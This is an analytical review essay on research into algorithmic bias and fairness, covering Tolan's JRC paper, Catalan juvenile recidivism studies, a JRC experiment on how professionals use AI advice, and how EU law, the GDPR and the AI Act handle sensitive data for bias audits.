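Some systems spread stereotypes without making a decision about anyone. Tolan, following Crawford, calls this representational harm. Image searches for "CEO" returned mostly men. When a user translated "She is a doctor. He is a nurse." into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English, Google Translate swapped the pronouns. Tolan worries that people who see such results daily will take them as normal.

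It is harder to say whether these results are biased in Tolan's sense of deviating from a true state, because most chief executives are men. A later study avoided this difficulty by looking at age. Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan reported in *Nature* in 2025 that ChatGPT, when writing CVs, made women younger and less experienced than men. It also gave higher ratings to older male applicants. Working men and women do not differ systematically in age, so the age gap in the CVs was a distortion. Newer models have since replaced the one they tested.

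### The hungry judges

Tolan contrasts machine learning with human judges, whose decisions may vary with mood or hunger. Tolan cites two sources for this, including a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and two colleagues. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a food break.

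In the same journal that year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last, who were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show another way the effect could be overestimated. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will produce a run of refusals before it.

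Tolan mentions neither challenge to the study. Together they make it weak evidence that hunger sways judges, and even weaker evidence for the size of the effect. Even if the effect is real, it makes rulings depend on the time of day, not on a prisoner's group. A machine would remove that inconsistency but could still consistently discriminate against some groups.

### Machine learning and professional judgement in Catalonia

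In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019) compared machines with professionals directly. They used data on all 4,753 young people who finished a sentence in Catalonia's juvenile justice system in 2010 for offences committed between the ages of 12 and 17. They analysed the 855 whom professionals had assessed with SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. Of those 855, 321 had re-offended by the end of 2015.

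With SAVRY, a professional rates 24 risk factors, such as past violence and poor school achievement, as low, moderate or high, and notes whether six protective factors are present. The professional then uses judgement rather than a formula to give an overall rating. The assessments took place near the end of the sentences and did not affect them. Since everyone was released whatever their rating, the data avoid the selective-labels problem that complicates bail research.

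The team used AUC (area under the curve) to compare SAVRY with seven kinds of machine-learning model. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen re-offender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not re-offend. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of the 24 SAVRY risk factors | 0.64 |
| Professional's overall rating | 0.66 |
| Best model using SAVRY information | 0.66 |
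| Best model using demographics and criminal history | 0.70 |
| Best model using both | 0.71 |

Out of 100 such pairs, the best model would rank 71 correctly and the SAVRY sum 64. Most of this gain came from the additional information, since a model with only the SAVRY information did no better than the professionals. Logistic regression, a long-established statistical technique, was among the best performers, so the gain did not require sophisticated methods.

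The comparison also puts SAVRY at a disadvantage because it was designed to assess the risk of violence and guide treatment, while the models were trained on this same data to predict re-offending of any kind.

### Who bore the errors

The more accurate models distributed their errors less evenly. Among people who did not re-offend, foreigners were almost twice as likely as Spaniards to be wrongly rated high risk, and men were more likely than women to be. Models that used demographic information more often missed women who went on to re-offend. The SAVRY sum stayed within 20 percent of equality between the sexes and had a smaller gap by nationality than the models.

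However, both the SAVRY sum and the professionals' ratings wrongly flagged young people of Maghrebi (North African) origin more often than Spaniards, and the gap was larger for the professionals' ratings.

Different re-offending rates explain part of the pattern. Forty percent of men and 20 percent of women re-offended, as did 46 percent of foreigners and 32 percent of Spaniards. The SAVRY sum hardly reflects the difference by nationality, since foreigners averaged only one point more than Spaniards out of a possible 48. This helps to equalise error rates, but it also makes high-risk ratings correct less often for Spaniards, an effect the study does not report. If both groups had a false positive rate of 35 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent, 59 percent of the foreigners rated high risk would re-offend, compared with 45 percent of the Spaniards. SAVRY is therefore fair by ProPublica's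 standard but probably not by Northpointe's.

Some of the comparisons rest on very few people. The sample includes 108 women, of whom 22 re-offended, so reclassifying one of those 22 changes the women's false negative rate by almost five percentage points. The study's error bars show how much the results varied when the team retrained the models 50 times on the same 855 people, so they do not reflect the uncertainty from small groups. The study also measures re-offending by re-arrest, so stricter policing of foreigners could have inflated their measured re-offending rate. And because professionals tended to use SAVRY for young people with a higher risk of violence, the results may not hold for the other 3,898 young people.

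### Attempts to remove the disparity

The same four researchers then looked for the causes of the bias in *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) by altering the training data in two ways. In one, they added copies of existing cases until both groups had the same re-offending rate. In the other, they used an established technique, called learning fair representations, to remove information about group membership from the data. They used both methods to diagnose the problem and did not recommend either as a remedy.

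Equalising re-offending rates between groups and removing group information both narrowed the gaps, so unequal re-offending rates and features linked to sex or nationality each explain some of them. Neither method reliably eliminated the gaps. Equalising the rates lowered the AUC by about 0.01 on average, and removing group information lowered it by about 0.06.

Some of the apparent improvement came from treating the favoured group worse. When the models used all features, removing group information led them to flag more harmless Spaniards but no fewer harmless foreigners. In some tests by sex, the correction went too far and the models began to discriminate against women. Equalising the rates for foreigners as a whole left Maghrebi youths at a disadvantage, while one model began to favour Latin Americans.

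The models also relied mostly on facts that a young person cannot change, such as sex, nationality, age at the time of the offence and criminal history. SAVRY includes many factors that can change, such as drug use and friendships with other offenders. Miron and colleagues object that a justice system meant to reintegrate young people should not base its decisions on traits beyond their control. This objection would apply even if the models' error rates were equal.

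### Is the gain in accuracy typical?

In *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Argudo Palacios and Mechraoui (2026) found five studies that combined machine learning with structured assessments of young offenders or compared the two.

| Country | Young people | Machine learning AUC | Comparison AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Washington State assessment) | 227,451 | 0.72 | 0.71 (logistic regression) |
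| United States (Florida assessment) | 11,472 | 0.74 | 0.74 (logistic regression) |
| Singapore | 3,744 | 0.69 | 0.64 (logistic regression) |
| Japan | 5,942 | 0.75 | 0.67 (assessment score) |
| Spain | 855 | 0.73 | 0.64 (SAVRY) |

The Spanish entry is the 2020 Catalan paper. The two largest gains, in Spain and Japan, came from comparisons with an assessment score. More complex methods gained little or nothing over logistic regression in the two American studies, which had the largest samples. The reviewers infer that data quality limits accuracy more than the choice of algorithm does.

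The review covers fairness in much less detail. Its finding that machine learning can create disparities by sex and nationality comes from the Catalan paper alone, so the review does not independently confirm that result. Five studies with different tools, populations and definitions of re-offending are also too few to establish a general limit on accuracy.

### How professionals use machine advice

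In the Catalan studies, nobody acted on the models' predictions. Tolan had called for research on how people use machine advice, and she later contributed to the early stages of a JRC experiment on that question. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) examines whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending.

Researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also borrowed 100 points, which an investment turned into 300, and then decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

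The team then asked 1,411 professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Human resources staff chose whom to hire to do the sums, and bankers chose whom to lend to. They earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The team told those with advice which kind of model it came from, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

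The warning made no visible difference, as professionals followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans overall, although the bankers among them did not discriminate by gender or nationality. The preference for women disappeared with the fair models, while the generic models led professionals to favour men and Germans. A 2024 conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

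Ignoring the advice also cost the professionals money, as the average results of the applicants show.

| | Applicants chosen by professionals | Applicants recommended by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI | 110 points repaid | 120 points repaid |
| Lending, fair AI | 107 points repaid | 115 points repaid |
| Hiring, generic AI | 60 sums | 65 sums |
| Hiring, fair AI | 60 sums | 61 sums |

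These figures probably make the AI look better than it is, because the team trained and assessed the models on the same 528 applicants and did not set aside a separate group for a final test.

The JRC's public summaries emphasise different results. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals largely ignored the AI, in line with their own discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that the professionals were as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice. The two statements are compatible, but the data only partly support the claim about preferences. Professionals who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality did tend to choose it, but just as much without AI. The experiment therefore gives no sign that advice from a fair model helps people discriminate more precisely,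 which the team had suspected.

The experiment is good evidence that advice changes choices, because the three groups faced the same task and differed by design only in the advice they received. It is weaker evidence about whether oversight works. People who follow advice only slightly more often than chance weaken any prejudice in it, so the generic models would probably have discriminated more if they had decided alone. The "fair" models were fair only in that they did not use gender and nationality, and Tolan's review had judged that remedy inadequate. Choosing strangers to do sums for a few euros also lacks much of what shapes real hiring, such as interviews, colleagues and the prospect of working with the person.

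Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest how such pressures might affect them. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The interviewees were volunteers and too few to represent the other 1,398 professionals, but the experiment did lack feedback. Such feedback might have taught participants when to trust the AI's advice.

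## What the paper offered EU policymakers, and how it was used

Tolan wrote for European policymakers about research that was mostly American. COMPAS, stop-and-frisk and redlining are all American cases, and the researchers who studied them drew on American legal ideas. Tolan therefore had to connect the researchers' statistical criteria to European law.

### Discrimination in European law

Tolan traces the right to non-discrimination to three legal texts. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, religion, disability and age. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar list that ends with "other status", which leaves room for new grounds. The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, but every EU member state has joined it. Tolan also cites Articles 18 to 25 of the Treaty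 on the Functioning of the European Union, although only the first two concern discrimination and the rest deal with EU citizenship. Article 18 bans discrimination based on nationality, and Article 19 lets the EU legislate against discrimination on other grounds.

Tolan then matches American legal concepts to European ones. Disparate treatment roughly corresponds to direct discrimination, and disparate impact to indirect discrimination. Tolan links error-rate balance to indirect discrimination and also describes "discrimination based on scores", which occurs when a risk score predicts outcomes better for one group than another. That category comes from the statistical literature rather than from legislation.

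Tolan writes that only exceptional cases justify a breach of either principle. This is roughly right for direct discrimination, but EU law gives a broader defence against claims of indirect discrimination. A rule that disadvantages a group is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A bank whose credit model rejects more applicants from one ethnic group could argue that the model predicts default well and that no alternative would do the job with less harm. A company may therefore have to justify a system whose error rates differ between groups, but the difference does not prove that the system is unlawful.

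### Why ignoring protected attributes fails

Tolan rejects hiding protected attributes from the model, the obvious way to avoid direct discrimination, because other features can act as proxies for them. If most residents of a postcode belong to one ethnic minority, a model that gives people there lower scores disadvantages that minority. Tolan thinks large datasets almost always contain such proxies.

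Ignoring an attribute such as sex can also make a score less fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that women re-offended less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a court that ignores sex will overestimate the risk that women pose. Correcting the score would mean rating a man and a woman with identical records differently, which looks like direct discrimination. Setting a different risk threshold for each group to equalise error rates raises the same problem.

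Some researchers proposed a compromise in which developers use the protected attribute to train the model but not to make decisions. Tolan cites "Lipton et al. (2018)" against this idea, but the bibliography lists the wrong article, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), by Lipton, Wang and Smola. That article is about changes in how common an outcome is, such as when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same, and has nothing to do with discrimination. Tolan almost certainly meant *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, which tests this compromise. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) also dates that work to 2018 when citing it for the same finding.

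Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants for an employer that had hired only on experience. The women averaged 5 years' experience and the men 11, so an ordinary model trained on this record hired more men. The researchers then trained a model to equalise hiring rates without access to an applicant's sex when making decisions. To do this, it used hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but differed on average between the sexes. The new model rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men.

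If a person's sex can be calculated exactly from the rest of their record, removing it from a model's inputs need not change the model's decisions. Suppose z is the person's sex, x is everything else in the record, and z = g(x). Any decision rule f(x, z) can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which gives the same decisions using only x.

They also proved that openly setting a threshold for each group is at least as accurate. An employer that has decided what share of each group to hire will make the fewest mistakes by choosing the people in each group with the highest chance of success. A separate threshold for each group selects these people, while a model that relies on hair length will pass over some of them for less promising ones.

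Tolan summarises the paper as showing that the compromise does not prevent disparate impact. In fact, the method can equalise hiring rates, but it does so through hidden differences in treatment. This strengthens Tolan's objection, since the compromise was meant to avoid treating groups differently. But European employers still have no easy alternative, because separate thresholds, though more accurate, expose them to claims of direct discrimination.

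### The limits on sensitive data

Developers who want to check for indirect discrimination need to know which group each person belongs to. Tolan warns that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts the use of this information. She reports that the restrictions cover attributes such as gender and race on a narrow reading of the law, and also features that correlate with those attributes, such as postcodes, on a broad one.

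The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex, age or nationality. A company can therefore test its system for sex discrimination under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it faces stricter rules when it tests for discrimination by ethnicity, religion or disability.

In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) explain that a company needs more than a legitimate interest to process this specially protected data. It will often need explicit and freely given consent. Loan applicants have good reasons to refuse, since the lender might use the information against them or lose it in a data breach.

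### Auditing encrypted data

As a remedy, Tolan suggests a cryptographic method proposed by Kilbertus and colleagues. It lets a company and a regulator test a model for discrimination without either learning anyone's protected attributes. It also keeps the model hidden from the regulator.

Each person splits their attribute into two numbers, neither of which reveals it alone. Suppose 1 means that someone belongs to a minority, 0 means that they do not, and the arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 100. A woman in the minority picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to the regulator. She sends the company 1 minus 37, which is −36, or 64 after adding 100. A man outside the minority picks 80, sends it to the regulator, and sends the company 20.

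The company's numbers add up to 84. The regulator's add up to 117, which becomes 17. Adding 84 and 17 gives 101, which becomes 1, so the two organisations learn that one of the two people belongs to the minority but not which one. The actual system uses a far larger range of numbers and more complicated calculations, but it splits the information in the same way.

The method has three uses:

- Certification: the company and the regulator check whether an existing model meets a fairness criterion. If it does, the regulator receives a digital fingerprint of the model.
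- Training: they build a model that meets the criterion from the start.
- Verification: a person who has been refused a loan, for example, can ask the regulator to check that the certified model would have made the same decision.

Verification matters because a company could get one model certified and then use another. The regulator would discover the switch only if somebody challenged a decision on which the two models disagreed.

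The protection also depends on the company and the regulator not colluding, because they could combine their numbers to reveal everyone's attributes. The security proof assumes that both follow the protocol. Since neither can see the attributes, neither can check whether people reported them truthfully.

Users of the method must still choose a fairness criterion. Kilbertus and colleagues' version compares the share of each group that receives a favourable decision. With a minimum ratio of 80 percent, for instance, a model that approves 30 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would fail, because 30 is 75 percent of 40. This is a relaxed form of demographic parity, so Tolan's objections to that criterion apply here too. Kilbertus and colleagues expected that the method could also handle accuracy and error rates, but did not extend that expectation to predictive parity.

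Tolan notes that legislators would have to decide who performs such audits and who pays for them, but does not propose an answer. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that a public regulator would take part, such as a data protection authority or an anti-discrimination agency, but do not settle who would pay. Without a regulator, all the users would have to be online at the same time and the calculations would take far more computing power. A regulator would need public money and cryptographic expertise, while an auditor chosen and paid by the company would have a reason to please it. Research on fairness certificates has continued, including in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), but even with better cryptography, legislators would still have to decide who pays.

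### What the AI Act now allows

The EU has since relaxed its restrictions on using sensitive data to look for bias. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, included an exception in Article 10(5) for providers of high-risk systems. Providers are the organisations that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. According to *Recital 70*, the exception is meant to protect people from discrimination that biased systems might cause. The exception was narrow. For example, a bank developing a model for mortgage decisions could use it but a dating app could not, according to *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

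The exception in Article 10(5) was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with a broader Article 4a.

| | Original AI Act | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Who may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) of any AI system |
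| When the exception applies | From 2 August 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
| When the main duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| When they apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The strict conditions remain. Processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must secure the data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why it was needed. The EU's two data protection bodies had asked for strict limits like these in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

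Article 4a addresses only part of the problem Tolan describes. It allows organisations to use data on ethnicity to find and correct bias, but it does not lift the ban on direct discrimination. A bank that finds its model wrongly rejects minority applicants more often than others could still face legal risk if it sets a separate threshold for them.

It is also unclear how Article 4a applies to encrypted audits. The article calls for advanced privacy protection, which favours the method. But it also bars anyone relying on the exception from sending sensitive data to other parties or giving them access to it. In the encrypted method, people send half of the information to the company and half to the regulator, and neither half reveals anything alone. A court could decide that no other party has access to the data, or it could treat the joint calculation as access. Other researchers had proposed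 sending readable data to a trusted outside auditor, which would conflict with this ban more clearly.

For now, organisations are allowed to look for bias, but in most cases the AI Act does not require them to. Article 4a states that its wider permission does not oblige them to do so. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the European Union has postponed that duty along with the others in the table. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged older model without ever meeting these requirements, though general discrimination and data protection law would still apply.

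### Five questions about each decision

Tolan's practical advice begins with five questions, which developers should answer before choosing a fairness criterion:

- Who are the stakeholders?
- What is the role of each?
- What immediate costs does each face?
- What long-term costs or consequences does the decision have for each?
- Do legal or moral foundations already exist?

Tolan briefly applies the questions to criminal justice. The analysis can start by comparing public safety with the short-term and long-term costs of imprisonment, but Tolan wants it to show how those costs fall on different people. In Broward County, for example, a single total would not show that detaining a low-risk defendant might leave the county paying for a jail bed and the defendant without a job.

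The questions make it harder to treat the choice of a criterion as purely technical, but they do not settle how developers should weigh a defendant's lost job against a possible victim's injury, or who should make that judgement. Tolan's list of stakeholders includes decision-makers, the people affected and the general public, but not the companies that sell the systems. It should include them too, as Northpointe's part in the COMPAS dispute shows.

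### Recommendations for developers and researchers

Tolan recommends that developers work with experts in the field where a system will be used and make the system explainable, meaning that people can understand and challenge its decisions. Publishing the source code is not enough to make a system explainable. Tolan also wants researchers to study how data came to be recorded, improve its quality, and use causal methods to find sources of bias.

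The evidence that faulty records can make a fairness adjustment harmful is a strong argument for better data. The AI Act has a similar aim, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page summarises it as requiring relevant, representative and error-free data for high-risk systems. But developers cannot fix every fault by collecting more data. If police stop one group too often, additional police records will repeat the problem.

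Tolan gives less evidence for having more diverse development teams, citing only a conference talk by Kate Crawford. A diverse team may notice stereotypes that others miss, but Tolan gives no data on how often this happens or whether it changes the finished system.

Tolan also calls for frequent re-evaluation, because no algorithm stays fair forever. Once a model is in use, feedback can change its effects, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Tolan does not suggest how often to repeat the tests, who should run them, or what should happen to a system that fails.

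### Is discrimination a technical fault?

The gaps in these recommendations matter more in light of a later criticism. In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), Balayn and Gürses argued that EU institutions were treating discrimination as a fault in data or software that developers could correct. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of organisations that defend rights online, commissioned the report but did not adopt it as its own position.

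Balayn and Gürses examined policy documents from European institutions, including the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI and its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They found that the documents favoured correcting datasets and gave little attention to the limits of doing so. They also thought this approach gave technology companies too much power, because the companies would decide what counted as discrimination and whether they had done enough about it.

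Balayn and Gürses also object that a system can distribute harm equally and still be harmful. Their example is subprime credit (expensive loans to people with poor credit records), which lenders have aimed mainly at vulnerable groups. Offering exploitative loans equally to every ethnic group would not make the loans fair. They therefore want evaluators to examine a system's purpose as well as its results.

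Tolan's paper avoids some of these faults by emphasising the limits of statistical criteria and the history behind differences between groups. But most of its advice is for developers and researchers, and it assumes that they will build the system. None of the five questions is directly about whether an institution should use an algorithm at all, although an honest account of the drawbacks might raise that question. Tolan also says little about how affected people could get a harmful system withdrawn.

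Balayn and Gürses accept that technical bias audits are necessary for now and can reveal obvious harm before a deeper investigation. They therefore disagree with Tolan less than the title of their report suggests, and mainly about who should have power over the audit. They want auditors to be independent of the companies, affected people to be able to demand an audit, and enforcement against systems that fail.

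They want hard limits on access to sensitive data, partly because collecting more information about minorities could increase surveillance of them. But without this data, an auditor may be unable to detect discrimination by ethnicity. They call for research into audits that do not need it. Encrypted audits would reduce the privacy risk, but people would still have to assign themselves to categories that somebody else chose.

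Article 4a is open to their criticism because it lets more companies handle sensitive data while leaving many of them free to decide whether to look for bias. But the AI Act as a whole is broader than the policy they described in 2021. It bans some uses of AI and requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

### Evidence of the paper's influence

The AI Act's exception for sensitive data addresses a problem that Tolan's paper described years earlier, but this is not evidence that the paper influenced the law. Indrė Žliobaitė and Bart Custers, whom Tolan cites, had already argued in 2016 that developers might need sensitive data to avoid discrimination.

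Neither Recital 70 of the original Act nor the recital that explains Article 4a mentions Tolan, but this proves little because EU recitals, which state the reasons for a law, seldom cite research. Balayn and Gürses do not cite the paper either, even though they examined EU policy on the same subject.

The RePEc record for Tolan's paper lists related works, including a later study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer of doctors' errors. RePEc selects these works because they share references with the paper or because the same later works cite both. A work can therefore appear on the list even if its authors did not use Tolan's paper.

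The closest link to later policy research is the JRC's experiment on machine advice. Tolan contributed to that experiment, so it shows continuity in the JRC's research rather than the paper's influence on outside policymakers.

Other researchers have cited the Catalan studies and used their findings, for example in the 2026 review of risk assessments for young offenders, but these citations are not evidence that anyone has used Tolan's 2018 review.
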